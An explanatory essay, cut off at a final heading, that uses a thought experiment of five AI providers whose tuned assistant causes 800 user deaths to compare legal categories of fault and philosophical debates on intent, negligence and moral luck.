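# Does a provider's intent matter when an AI model causes harm?

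## What is being compared, and what do the legal words for fault mean?

An AI company's intent is what it means to bring about when it builds a model and puts it on the market. If the model harms people, how much that intent matters depends on the kind of case. A prosecutor may need to prove it to convict someone of murder, while a widow suing for compensation may never need to mention it. Real cases differ in too many ways to show the effect of intent alone, so a thought experiment is useful. Suppose one company deliberately adjusts its model so that slightly more of its users die, and another causes the same number of deaths through carelessness. Is the first company more responsible than the second?

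A provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Suppose a provider has 100 million users, and in an ordinary year 800 of every 100,000 die from all causes, or 800,000 in total. The provider then makes a change to its model that raises mortality among users by 0.1%, from 800 to 800.8 per 100,000. This results in 800 excess deaths a year, meaning deaths above the number that would have occurred without the change. The added risk per user is 8 in a million per year.

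The numbers are invented, but they are about the right size for a whole population. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 3,094,593 US deaths in 2025, an age-adjusted rate of 689.2 per 100,000. A chatbot's users are probably younger than the country as a whole. The rate among Americans aged 25 to 34 was 111.1, and if all 100 million users were that age, the same 0.1% would mean about 111 extra deaths. The comparison between providers works with either figure. It also assumes that everyone knows the model caused the 800 deaths, which is generous because in practice they would be very hard to find among 800,000 others.

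### Where a purpose could enter a model

A provider first trains a language model on an enormous body of text, a phase engineers call pre-training. This produces a general-purpose system that still needs work before it is a good product. Tuning means changing an existing model's behaviour, commonly in one of three ways. Staff can train the model further on sample conversations that contain the kind of answer they want. They can give each of the model's answers a score, called a reward, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Or they can write standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. People pick the samples, decide what earns a high score and write the instructions, so someone who wanted users to die could act on that wish at any of those points.

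Engineers also speak of a model's "objective", which is easy to mistake for a purpose. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, explain that an objective is a mathematical function used during training, while a "goal" is the developers' informal wish about how the model should behave, which nobody can write directly in mathematics. The two can differ. For example, a typical training objective rewards text that resembles the training data, but no developer's goal is a model that copies its data. Cooper and colleagues also describe the models as lacking intent or feeling. Whether or not that is true of every later model, the thought experiment concerns the intent of people who work for the provider, and two groups of people can use the same reward function while wanting quite different things.

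### Five providers and the same 800 deaths

Suppose five providers each release a model that kills the same number of users in the same way, and only the providers' states of mind differ. Each model is a general assistant that some users ask about their health. After tuning, it is a little too reassuring, so a user with chest pain is slightly more likely than before to read that it can wait until Monday. Most of these users come to no harm, but 800 a year die.

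At the deliberate provider, managers want more users to die, so they give higher scores to answers that delay treatment.

The knowing provider wants people to use its model more, so in training it rewards the model when users return. Users return more often to an assistant that soothes them. Before release, the company's own analysts calculate that the change will cause about 800 deaths a year. Nobody at the company doubts the figure, but the managers release the model anyway. They would be glad if the analysts were wrong.

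The reckless provider chooses the same reward for the same commercial reason. An engineer warns that some sick users may wait too long to see a doctor. The managers accept that the danger is serious, decide against a study that would measure it, and go ahead.

The careless provider never considers that the model might be faulty. A reasonable developer would have run a routine set of medical test questions, which would have exposed the fault in an afternoon, and a small correction would have removed it.

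The careful provider ran those tests and several more, paid doctors to probe the model, and monitored it after release. The harmful pattern appeared only in certain long conversations, and no test known at the time would have caught it.

A real company may employ hundreds of people who knew and wanted different things. For now, we assume that everyone who had a say in the release had the same state of mind.

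### The criminal law's four states of mind

American criminal lawyers have a standard vocabulary for most of this, which comes from the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote for legislatures to adopt. The Code has no legal force of its own, but *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) counts twenty-five states whose provisions on culpability it influenced. Culpability is the blame a person or company deserves for an act, as distinct from the harm the act did. Older statutes relied on words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which have no fixed meaning. The Code's four terms were meant to replace them, according to H2O's *MPC culpability definitions*, a casebook note for law students.

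Section 2.02, as it appears in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, contains the definitions. For a result such as a death, a person acts

- purposely, if causing the death is the person's conscious object;
- knowingly, if the person is aware that the death is practically certain to follow;
- recklessly, if the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death, in a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in that situation;
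- negligently, if the person should have been aware of such a risk, and the failure to see it is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take.

Lawyers rank these from most to least culpable. In the Supreme Court case *Borden v. United States* (2021), Justice Elena Kagan illustrated the top two with a pair of drivers. One steers straight at a neighbour he hates, wanting to hit him, and so acts purposely. The other is fleeing a crime, sees a pedestrian in his path and keeps going, although he would have preferred a clear road. He acts knowingly, "whatever his affirmative desire" (Kagan, quoted in American Law Institute, 2021). A provider that knows its model will cause harm is in the second driver's position, except that it cannot identify the people who will be harmed.

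*Borden* concerned the difference between knowledge and recklessness. A federal statute imposes a minimum of fifteen years in prison on people who illegally possess a gun after three convictions for a "violent felony". The Court decided that an offence is not a violent felony if a person can commit it recklessly. Kagan, writing for four justices, reasoned that a reckless person does not direct force at anybody.

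Other rules in the Code also affect the five providers. The word "person" can include a corporation. Proof of a more culpable state of mind satisfies any requirement for a less culpable one, so the deliberate provider cannot escape a charge of reckless killing by showing that it acted on purpose. If a criminal statute doesn't specify a state of mind, the prosecution must show at least recklessness, so many offences don't cover the careless provider. Even an offence of negligence may not cover it, because the Code requires a gross deviation from reasonable care. Skipping a routine medical test on a product with 100 million users might well be a gross deviation, but not every failure to take reasonable care is.

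Under the Code, the line between recklessness and knowledge depends on whether the offence requires knowledge of a fact or of a result. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it does not exist. Knowledge of a result requires awareness that it is practically certain. Managers who think it highly probable that their model gives dangerous advice therefore know that it does, but that awareness alone does not mean they know users will die as a result.

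The careful provider fits none of the four definitions. It could be guilty only of an offence that requires no fault. The Code limits these to minor violations and to offences under other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to require no fault. Federal law has some "public welfare" or "regulatory" offences of this type, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mens Rea*.

### The civil law's version

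An injured person who wants money relies on tort law, the part of civil law that deals with wrongful harm. Tort lawyers use a similar ladder, from intentional harm through recklessness and negligence to strict liability, but some of the shared words have different meanings in tort law.

Negligence is the most common claim. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the injured person has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the injury is of a kind the law recognises, and that the breach caused it. Ordinary carelessness is enough, so a careless provider that could not be prosecuted may still lose a lawsuit. The test is objective, so what the developer actually thought does not matter. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) says courts would expect every developer, hobbyist or expert, to know what a reasonably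 prudent developer knows. Ignorance of a common technique is no excuse, and neither is following industry practice if the whole industry is lax. But a reasonable developer need not have adopted cutting-edge research, which protects careful providers.

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm regardless of fault. Its best-known form is product liability, which makes sellers pay for harm caused by defective products. The injured person must show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. One common justification is that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than the person it injures. In principle, a careful provider therefore owes as much as a careless one. In practice, Choi observes, notions of reasonableness now govern most of product liability, and it remains unsettled whether an AI system counts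 as a "product" when teams of people continually manage it behind the scenes. Courts might therefore disagree about whether a careful provider owes full compensation or nothing.

It may also be hard to prove whether a provider was careless or careful. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, reports that many tort scholars think negligence or a defect will ordinarily be infeasible to prove in AI cases because the systems' decisions are so opaque. If they are right, the families of the 800 could struggle to win against either provider unless a rule lets them recover without proving negligence or a defect.

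Civil law defines intent more broadly than the Model Penal Code does. The American Law Institute also publishes the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law that courts often follow. Under the third Restatement, as quoted in CALI's *Intent*, a person intends a consequence if they act with the purpose of producing it or know that it is substantially certain. Under the Code, "intentionally" means only "purposely". So a provider that knows harm is substantially certain, but does not aim at it, seems to intend the harm under civil law, while under the Code it acts knowingly but without intent. Lawyers use the term "oblique intent" when someone foresees a result as practically certain without aiming at it.

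Civil recklessness is the least clearly defined of these concepts. Rapp (2008), in *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, calls it one of the murkiest standards in tort and finds that judges often seem to apply it by moral intuition. The second Restatement's definition covers people who know of the danger, and also people who know facts from which a reasonable person would have seen it, provided the risk is substantially greater than negligence requires. The Code's definition requires actual awareness of the risk. A provider that had alarming test results on file but never understood them might therefore be reckless in a civil case and only negligent in a criminal one.

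| Provider | Attitude to the 800 deaths | Model Penal Code | Tort law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Wants them | Purpose | Intent |
| Knowing | Is practically certain of them, wants something else | Knowledge | Intent |
| Reckless | Sees a serious risk and goes ahead | Recklessness | Recklessness |
| Careless | Misses a risk it should have seen | Negligence, if the lapse is gross | Negligence |
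| Careful | Could not reasonably have foreseen them | No fault | Strict liability, if any |

### Motive

None of these labels refers to motive. In *People v. Hillhouse* (2002), the California Supreme Court described motive as the reason a person chooses to commit a crime, and distinguished it from the mental state the crime requires. Under the standard jury instructions of the Judicial Council of California (2016), the prosecution does not have to prove a motive. According to the legal publisher Nolo, prosecutors usually try to prove one anyway because it helps convince a jury.

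Sorting providers by motive gives a different grouping from sorting them by intent. The deliberate provider's managers act purposely whether they hate their users, own a pension business that saves money when pensioners die, or believe the planet has too many people. The knowing, reckless and careless providers could all be motivated by profit and still differ in culpability.

A friendly motive does not rule out intent either. In a 1993 Louisiana case that CALI reprints, a welder named Michael Derouen blew gas from his torch between a co-worker's legs as a prank. The gas ignited and the co-worker suffered second-degree burns. A jury found no intentional tort, but the appeal court reversed. Derouen had meant the gas to touch his co-worker, or had been substantially certain that it would, and that was enough for the tort of battery whether or not he intended the burns.

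### What "responsible" can mean

The remaining ambiguity is in the word "responsible". A question about responsibility can be about whether the act was wrong, who is to blame for it and how much, who must pay for the harm, or who may be punished.

The answers can differ within a single case. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody has acted wrongly, deserves some blame and may get a ticket, but, as Choi points out, nobody can sue the driver for negligence because nobody was injured. Under strict liability, a careful provider must pay for 800 deaths even though it deserves little or no blame. Releasing the model was wrong if acts are judged by their results, but not if they are judged by what the provider could have known.

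Payment and punishment also overlap in American law. Compensation is meant to make up for the injured person's loss, and its amount depends on the size of that loss. In exceptional cases, a court can add punitive damages to the compensation in order to punish and deter. The Congressional Research Service describes them as a response to particularly egregious behaviour. A person could therefore consistently hold that the deliberate and the careless provider owe the same compensation to the same 800 families, and that the deliberate provider should also pay punitive damages and face prosecution.

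## Is it worse to mean the deaths than to cause the same number by carelessness?

The deliberate provider and the careless provider each released a model that tells some users with chest pain to wait until Monday, and each provider has killed 800 people. Under almost any moral theory, both releases are inexcusable. Philosophers disagree about whether wanting the deaths makes the deliberate provider's act worse or only shows that worse people did it. A few also doubt that the careless provider deserves any blame.

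### Harm as an aim and harm as a side effect

Catholic moral theologians have long distinguished harm that a person aims at from harm that a person causes along the way. Their doctrine of double effect is the view that someone may sometimes cause a death as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same death as an end or as a means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the idea goes back to Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian. He argued that a man under attack may kill his attacker if he means only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Joseph Mangan, writing in 1949, listed four conditions that must all hold at once:

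- the act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral;
- the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
- the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
- there is a proportionately serious reason for permitting the bad effect.

The standard illustration compares two bomber pilots. In the version in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan, 2009), both are fighting a just war and bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and knows that the children will die too. The terror bomber hits the facility only because the explosion will be big enough to flatten the hospital, and he hopes the deaths will frighten the enemy government into surrender. The pilots make the same movements, kill the same children and win the same war. Defenders of double effect hold that only the tactical bomber may drop his bombs.

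The deliberate provider fails the second condition. The careless provider is harder to judge, because double effect guides people who foresee a harm and are deciding whether to accept it, and the careless provider did not foresee any. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that a harm is never justified merely because nobody intended it. For example, a doctor may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if her aim is to stop the pain. Plausible versions of the doctrine also require people to look for less harmful ways to get what they want, and the careless provider skipped an afternoon of tests. Under double effect, then, both companies acted wrongly. Its defenders would add only that the deliberate provider's kind of conduct is much harder to justify, or impossible to justify on the strict Catholic version.

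The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out a well-known gap in the doctrine of double effect. A terror bomber who kills children to force a surrender doesn't strictly need them dead. He needs them to look dead until the enemy surrenders, and his plan would still have worked if they all turned up alive afterwards. Similarly, a provider whose owners also run a pension business could say it only needs the pension payments to stop, which would also happen if the pensioners forgot to claim them. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warns that if people intend only the bare minimum their plans require, hardly any killing counts as intended and the doctrine forbids almost nothing. Managers who want their users dead out of hatred can't make this argument, because the deaths are their aim.

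### Making use of the victims

The American philosopher Warren Quinn tried to close the gap by looking at the victim's part in the plan. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), he objected to any choice in which a person directly intends to affect someone and thereby harms them, whether or not the harm itself is intended. He called this direct agency. It covers the terror bomber, who intends the blast to hit the children, but not the tactical bomber, whose plan would work just as well if the hospital were empty.

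Quinn thought direct agency was worse because it involves a "morally offensive presumption that the victim is available for one's purposes". This is more precise than the familiar complaint that it is wrong to use people. Reibetanz (1998) notes in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect* that this cruder account would also make it wrong to benefit people as a means, which is hard to believe.

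Quinn's account fits the two providers well. The deliberate provider trained the model to keep a user with chest pain at home, and its plan would fail if no sick person consulted the model. The careless provider has no plan that involves her illness, and would have been just as happy if she had gone straight to hospital. Both failed her, but only the deliberate provider used her to carry out a plan. Quinn held that direct agency needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency, though he did not think it was always forbidden. The deliberate provider has no justification.

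Quinn's view is hard to apply to a risk this small. He believed that a bad intention only magnifies a wrong, so it makes an act worse only if the act would violate one of the victim's rights whatever the person intended. Each user's added risk is 8 in a million a year. Many useful products carry risks of about that size, and it isn't obvious that selling one violates anybody's rights.

McMahan's 1994 paper describes a man who asks his rich uncle to run out into the rain and roll up the car windows. The nephew ignores the one-in-a-million chance of lightning as negligible, but lightning kills the uncle. In a second version, the nephew stands to inherit and sends his uncle out hoping that lightning will strike him, and it does. The request violates no right in either version, so Quinn's theory gives no basis for distinguishing them, but McMahan thinks the nephew's intention transforms the morality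 of what he did.

He therefore drops the requirement that the act violate a right. In his revised view, an act is open to a special objection if the agent means to affect someone in a way that is itself bad for them, or that the agent believes will seriously harm them. He counts exposure to risk as bad in itself. The objection therefore applies to the deliberate provider's treatment of every user whose risk it purposely raised, including those who never fall ill.

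### Thomson and Scanlon's objection

Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that intent has no bearing on whether an act is permissible. Imagine that one of the pilots asks in advance whether he may bomb the facility. It would be very odd, she wrote, to reply that it depends on what he would be intending at the time, as though he had to look inward for the answer. In her view, it depends on who will die and what the bombing will achieve. She also described a doctor who dislikes a dying patient and enjoys giving him a painkiller that will end both his pain and his life. The doctor has a serious moral fault, but the patient shouldn't have to wait for a nicer doctor. Thomson thought that people confuse whether an act is permissible with whether the person doing it is a bad person.

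In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, T. M. Scanlon argues that people use moral principles both to decide what to do and to judge afterwards how somebody decided. If I break a promise because it pays, you may criticise me for caring too much about money, but the act was wrong because I had promised. In the same way, terror bombing is wrong because frightening a population is not the sort of benefit that can justify killing civilians. The pilot is mistaken in thinking that it is, but his mistake is not what makes the bombing impermissible.

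Suppose a manager at the deliberate provider asks whether she may reward answers that delay treatment. She may not, because about 800 people will die and nothing could justify that. We don't need to know why she wants to do this to answer her. A manager at the careless provider may not skip the medical questions either, because people could die and the test takes an afternoon.

Scanlon still thinks intent matters a great deal to blame. Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, separates an act's permissibility from its meaning. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, explains that "meaning" here is the significance, for the person acting and for others, of being willing to do the thing for that reason. To blame someone is to conclude that their reasons reveal attitudes that damage their relations with other people, and to change one's own attitude towards them accordingly.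 A user who learns that the careless provider never ran the test has reason to stop trusting its competence, while one who learns what the deliberate provider intended has reason to regard it as an enemy.

The disagreement is clearest if we change the example so that releasing the model could be permissible. Suppose that an assistant saves 5,000 users a year by sending them to hospital early and kills 800 by wrongly reassuring them, and that nobody knows how to keep the benefit without the harm. One provider releases it to save the 5,000, while another releases an identical model because it wants the 800 to die. Either release saves a net 4,200 lives a year. On Thomson's and Scanlon's view, if the release is permissible for the well-meaning provider, it is permissible for the malicious one too.

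McMahan would disagree. He discusses Thomson's case of Alfred, who buys what he believes is poison to hasten his dying wife's death, when it is in fact the only cure for her illness. Thomson says that Alfred may surely give it to her. McMahan says that he may not give it to her in order to kill her, but that if the medicine is so expensive that nobody can demand that he provide it, the rest of us ought to encourage him to go ahead. By the same reasoning, the malicious provider acts impermissibly if it releases the model, but everyone else should hope that it does. McMahan thinks people are responsible mainly for their own intentions and have comparatively little reason to police other people's, apart from the harm that follows.

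He also answers Thomson's point about looking inward. People who want to act permissibly usually settle what they may do before they form an intention, so they have no intention yet to inspect. The terror bomber is different because he already has his reason and can sensibly ask whether he may act on it. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, replies to Thomson by distinguishing a type of act from a single instance of it. He argues that double effect, properly stated, was never about the character of the particular person acting.

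Scanlon further argues that permissibility concerns only what people can choose, and that nobody can choose what to see as a reason. McMahan thinks this argument would also rule out duties that people do have. For example, a man might easily be able to save a stranger's life, but have nothing to gain by it and not see her need as a reason to act. If he can't choose to see her need as a reason, Scanlon's view apparently implies that he has no duty to save her.

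Lillehammer gives a more everyday counterexample. Suppose I tell your friends, truthfully and in front of you, that the judges at a talent contest turned away from your performance in disgust, purely to humiliate you. My reason for telling them is part of what I did, and most people who understood what I was doing would need no further explanation of why it was wrong.

McMahan wrote in 2009 that double effect had probably become a minority position among moral philosophers. But critics such as Thomson and Scanlon can agree that the deliberate provider deserves far more blame than the careless one. Philosophers still dispute whether the deliberate provider's victims have an additional complaint. Frances Kamm, another critic of the doctrine, says that the terror bomber's victims have no right to have him act only for good reasons. Quinn, by contrast, thinks that people's rights protect them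 more strongly against deliberate harm.

Scanlon's own exceptions seem to help Quinn's side here. Scanlon accepts that it is wrong to let a friend confide in you if you secretly plan to use what you hear against her, because she is relying on a false assumption about your intentions. He considers extending this to hospitals, where patients let staff do things to their bodies on the understanding that nobody there is trying to make them worse. He doubts that this understanding has to mention intentions, since it could be stated as a duty to treat patients, which benefits to other people can't override. Still, people who describe their symptoms to an assistant rely on much the same understanding as hospital patients. A careless provider fails them, but a deliberate one also deceives them about its intentions, inviting their trust in order to betray it. So one can reject double effect altogether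 and still find a wrong that only the deliberate provider commits.

### What intent predicts

Consequentialists judge acts by their results, and so far the results are identical. Each company's model caused 800 deaths, and a family whose father died waiting for Monday has lost him whichever company built the model.

But deaths after the first year count too. The careless provider wants its customers alive, so it has a strong reason to fix the fault once someone points it out. The deliberate provider wants the fault, so it will hide the evidence, keep the tuning in place and perhaps strengthen it. If the careless provider corrects its model after a year, the total stays at 800 deaths. If the deliberate provider escapes detection for five years, the total is 4,000, or 7,200 if it doubles the effect after the first year. Scanlon also accepts using intent to predict harm in this way, and calls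 it predictive significance.

A consequentialist therefore has a strong reason to treat the deliberate provider more severely, but that reason depends on the prediction being right. New owners might dismiss everyone involved in the deliberate tuning and undo it in a week. A habitually careless company could fix the chest-pain fault, then release a model with a different lethal fault, and then another. Regulators who looked only at expected deaths might sometimes have more reason to worry about the careless company.

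Suppose that both companies dissolve on the day the deaths come to light, and that nobody who worked for them ever works on a model again. There is then no future conduct to predict, so anyone who still thinks the deliberate managers behaved worse must have another reason. A consequentialist can reply that condemning killers is a useful habit, and that people shouldn't try to make exceptions for strange cases. That may well be true, but it explains why we should keep condemning the managers without settling whether they deserve it.

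### Does carelessness deserve blame at all?

Kimberly Ferzan and Larry Alexander (2011), two theorists of criminal law, argue in *Against Negligence Liability* that negligence is not culpable, mainly because negligent people lack the necessary control. Garrath Williams (2019), in *Taking Responsibility for Negligence and Non-negligence*, discusses their best-known example, in which two social-climbing parents leave their small child in a running bath while they greet dinner guests. They get caught up in the party and forget the child, who drowns. Williams thinks the parents fail any reasonable test of care, including Alexander and Ferzan's own test of whether someone showed enough concern for other people's interests. Alexander and Ferzan call the parents negligent but not culpable. They hold that a person is culpable only for a choice made with some awareness of the risk, and that the parents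 made no such choice. On their view, the reckless provider is to blame for the 800 deaths, because somebody thought about the danger and went ahead, but the careless provider is not.

Michael Moore and Heidi Hurd are also sceptical that inadvertence is blameworthy. In *Punishing the Awkward, the Stupid, the Weak, and the Selfish* they examine five explanations of why it might be, including that the person failed to use their capacity to notice the risk and that they have a defect of character. According to Williams, they conclude that negligence covers various failings with little in common. They accept that a lapse may reveal a vice, but deny that having a vice is the same as acting culpably.

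The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic answer. When someone breaks a vase and pleads that he just didn't think, people commonly reply that he should have thought, and Hart saw nothing unfair in that. As Greenberg explains Hart's argument in *But What Does that Say About Me?*, what counts is whether the person had the normal physical and mental capacities to do what the law requires and a fair opportunity to use them. Some people can't tell a dangerous situation from a harmless one, and they could not have helped what they did. But most people who fail to think could have thought, in the same sense that a thief could have left the money alone. The careless provider's developers knew how to run a routine set of medical questions and had an afternoon to do it.

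Joseph Raz, Hart's student, held instead that people are responsible for what results from their powers of rational agency, even when those powers misfire, as long as the conduct falls within their "domain of secure competence". This is the range of things they can reliably do without unusual effort. A driver who forgets to check his brakes and runs into the car ahead is responsible for the collision, because remembering to check was well within his abilities. He would not be responsible if he were developing dementia and remembering took a superhuman effort. Testing a model before release is as central to a developer's competence as checking the brakes is to a driver's.

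In *Who Knew?* (2009), George Sher argued against the assumption behind the sceptics' argument, that people are responsible only for what they are consciously aware of. He called this the searchlight view. In one of his examples, a mother leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, gets drawn into a long dispute there, and forgets about the dog. Sher proposed, roughly, that a person is responsible for a lapse if she should have noticed the danger and failed to because of the traits and attitudes that make her who she is.

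Greenberg argues that Hart and Raz overlook cases where a person was able to notice a risk but her failure to do so doesn't reflect badly on her. One developer forgets the medical test because she has been up for three nights with a sick child. Another never runs it because it has never occurred to him that users' health is his concern. They had the same ability and both failed to use it, but he is more to blame. Greenberg therefore holds that blame requires both the capacity to have done better and a failure that displays ill will or too little good will. On this view, the careless provider's culpability depends on why it overlooked the fault. The parents at the party also seem culpable, since their own social ambition distracted them from the bath.

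I find it hard to side with Alexander and Ferzan after reading the drowning case, but my intuition is a weak argument against them because they have already said they distrust intuition.

Garrath Williams has a better argument, based on what control is. He points out that conscious choice is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. Fluent speakers and competent drivers control what they do while barely thinking about it, and a person who knowingly gives in to temptation is a poor example of control. Williams treats control as something people achieve, largely together, by finding out about risks, arranging their surroundings to guard against them and agreeing on standards of care.

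A company can guard against forgetting more easily than two parents at a party can. A provider can write a checklist, require a signature before release, and make one team responsible for considering sick users, so that nobody has to rely on memory at the right moment. Williams also warns that blaming one person is often unfair, because others could have done more. The developer who forgot the test may deserve little blame, but the managers who built a company in which one person's forgetting could kill 800 people deserve more.

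### Carelessness that began with a choice

Some sceptics about negligence allow blame if the lapse goes back to an earlier decision. Suppose the careless provider's managers disbanded its medical review team a year before release to save money, knowing that this was wrong. On release day nobody thinks about chest pain, because the people whose job that was have left. The managers are then to blame for disbanding the team, and through that for what followed.

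This tracing argument justifies fewer judgements of blame than it seems to. The philosopher Gideon Rosen, whom Williams quotes, holds that the chain must end in a "knowing sin", an act the person recognised as wrong at the time. If the managers honestly believed that automated checks would do the reviewers' job, the chain leads back only to another innocent mistake. *The Innocence of Negligence* rejects the argument more broadly, claiming that earlier faults of character never make inadvertence blameworthy and that negligence liability in tort is really a form of strict liability.

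Wilful ignorance is easier to condemn. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), W. K. Clifford described a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He has doubts about whether it is seaworthy, talks himself out of them, lets it sail, and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford held him guilty of the passengers' deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was sound, because he had acquired that belief by stifling his doubts.

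The equivalent at an AI company is a manager who tells staff not to run the medical questions because a bad result would delay the launch. He can truthfully say afterwards that he didn't know the model was dangerous, but unlike the careless provider, he thought of the test and saw what it might reveal. Even Alexander and Ferzan can blame him, since he was aware of a risk when he decided. How much blame he deserves depends partly on what he would have done with a bad result. If he would have launched anyway, his ignorance only gave him an excuse, and he is nearly as culpable as a provider that knows of the deaths. If he would have fixed the model, he is less culpable, though still more so than someone who never thought of the test.

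### 8,000 careless deaths against 800 deliberate ones

If the careless provider's fault were ten times as deadly, it would raise its users' mortality by 1% and kill 8,000 of them in a year, while the deliberate provider would still kill 800.

If a regulator could prevent only one of these releases, and neither would have further effects, it should prevent the careless one, which would kill 7,200 more people. McMahan agrees, though he thinks intention affects permissibility. He imagines a choice between saving 100 people from murderers who are about to push them off a cliff and saving 101 others from stumbling off by accident. If the murderers could do no more harm afterwards, he would save the 101. He would even prevent 100 accidental deaths and one broken leg rather than 100 murders. An evil intention therefore adds very little to the case for preventing a death.

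Without McMahan's assumption, the answer depends on how long the deliberate provider stays in business. If the careless provider fixes its fault after a year, the deliberate provider matches its 8,000 deaths in ten years at a steady 800 a year. If the deliberate provider doubles the effect every year, its total passes 8,000 during the fourth year.

Blame doesn't grow in proportion to the number of deaths. On Alexander and Ferzan's view, the careless provider has no culpability whether it causes 800 deaths or 8,000. Those who think negligence is blameworthy can say that a larger danger calls for more care and is usually easier to spot, so missing it shows less concern for users. That makes the provider more culpable at 8,000 deaths than at 800, but hardly ten times more, and it still didn't want anyone to die. One can consistently think that the careless release was the worse event and that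 the managers who intended deaths are the worse offenders.

### A tuning that kills nobody

Suppose instead that the deliberate provider's tuning fails. Users find the soothing answers unconvincing and go to hospital anyway, so none of them dies because of the answers. The provider's managers wanted the same thing and took the same steps as before, and only luck made the outcome different.

Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "moral luck" in 1976, and Thomas Nagel replied in a paper with that title. Nagel observed that people think it unfair to judge someone for what was outside his control, yet they judge a murderer more harshly than a would-be murderer whose bullet hits a passing bird. Likewise, a driver who has neglected his brakes has little to reproach himself with if the road stays clear, but a great deal if a child runs into it. Nagel did not think this conflict had a satisfying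 solution.

Clifford would have seen no conflict, because he said that his shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. On that view, the managers whose tuning failed are as culpable as if it had succeeded, and more culpable than a careless provider that killed 800 people. Criminal law is partly consistent with his position, since it punishes attempts. McMahan's revised doctrine of double effect also covers the failed tuning, because he defined it by the effects a person intends rather than those that occur.

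Bernard Williams gave a reason for thinking that outcomes still matter. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel something that no bystander feels, and people would think less of him if he shrugged it off. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. It applies even to the careful provider, whose staff did everything they reasonably could but whose model still killed 800 people. The staff have done nothing to be ashamed of, but they are connected to those deaths, while the failed managers caused none. The dead users' families have a claim to an explanation and an apology, and perhaps to money.

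According to McMahan, Thomson thought that permissibility depends on the facts and that neither a person's intention nor his beliefs can change it, which is why it was permissible for Alfred to give his wife the supposed poison. This has the strange consequence that the tuning was permissible if it was in fact harmless, although the managers who ordered it are as bad as people can be. McMahan prefers to say that an act can be permissible in relation to the facts and impermissible in relation to what the person believed. This seems more useful for describing the failed managers, who will see that the death rate hasn't changed and may well order a stronger tuning.

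## Does a provider that knows some users will die intend those deaths?

The knowing provider's managers wanted users to come back more often, and released a model they were sure would kill about 800 users a year. They would make slightly more money if nobody died, because users who die stop using the model. In everyday English, it sounds wrong to say that they intended the deaths, but also wrong to call the deaths an accident.

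If anyone who knows an act will cause a death and does it anyway counts as intending the death, then so does nearly every large company that can foresee deaths among its customers, which is a problem for that definition. A carmaker can predict fairly accurately how many people will die in its cars next year, and the provider of even a very safe model would be in the same position. Suppose each of 100 million users faced an added risk of death of one in ten million a year, an eightieth of the risk in our example. On average ten of them would die that year, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 22,000.

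### From Bentham to Woollin

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham coined the term "oblique intent", as Ashton notes in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021). A result is directly intentional if the prospect of it helped move the person to act, and obliquely intentional if the person merely saw it as likely. In 1789 Bentham illustrated the idea with King William II, who died on a hunting trip in 1100, supposedly from Sir Walter Tyrrel's arrow. Suppose Tyrrel aimed at a stag, saw the king riding the same way, and realised he was as likely to hit one as the other. He didn't want to kill the king, but he shot anyway. Bentham called this killing intentional, though only obliquely.

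Bentham's definition covers consequences that are merely likely, so the reckless provider would also obliquely intend the deaths if its managers thought them likely. English judges once came close to this view. In *Hyam v DPP* (1974), a woman poured petrol through a rival's letter box and set it alight, killing two children. She said she had meant to frighten the rival. The House of Lords upheld her murder conviction, and most of the judges accepted that foreseeing a high probability of death or serious injury was enough.

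The Lords later narrowed the test, most famously in *R v Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son, fracturing his skull and killing him. The prosecution did not argue that he had wanted to hurt the child badly. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intent if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The Lords held that this blurred the line between intent and recklessness, and they replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter. Under the direction they approved, jurors may not find intent unless they feel sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant realised this.

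The direction sets out when jurors may find intent but does not require them to. In *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the Court of Appeal treated foresight of a virtual certainty as evidence of intent rather than as a form of intent. An English jury could therefore accept that the knowing provider's managers were certain that users would die and still decide that the managers did not intend those deaths.

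Ashton takes the standard example of oblique intent from the Law Commission, the body that reviews English law. A man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He doesn't want to kill the passengers, but he knows they will almost certainly die if it explodes. Hardly anyone would accept his claim that he intended only to destroy a plane. The knowing provider also has another aim and knows that people will die as a result of pursuing it. But each passenger is almost certain to die if the bomb explodes, whereas each of the provider's users has a 99.9992% chance of coming to no harm from the tuning in a given year.

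### Substantial certainty and its limits

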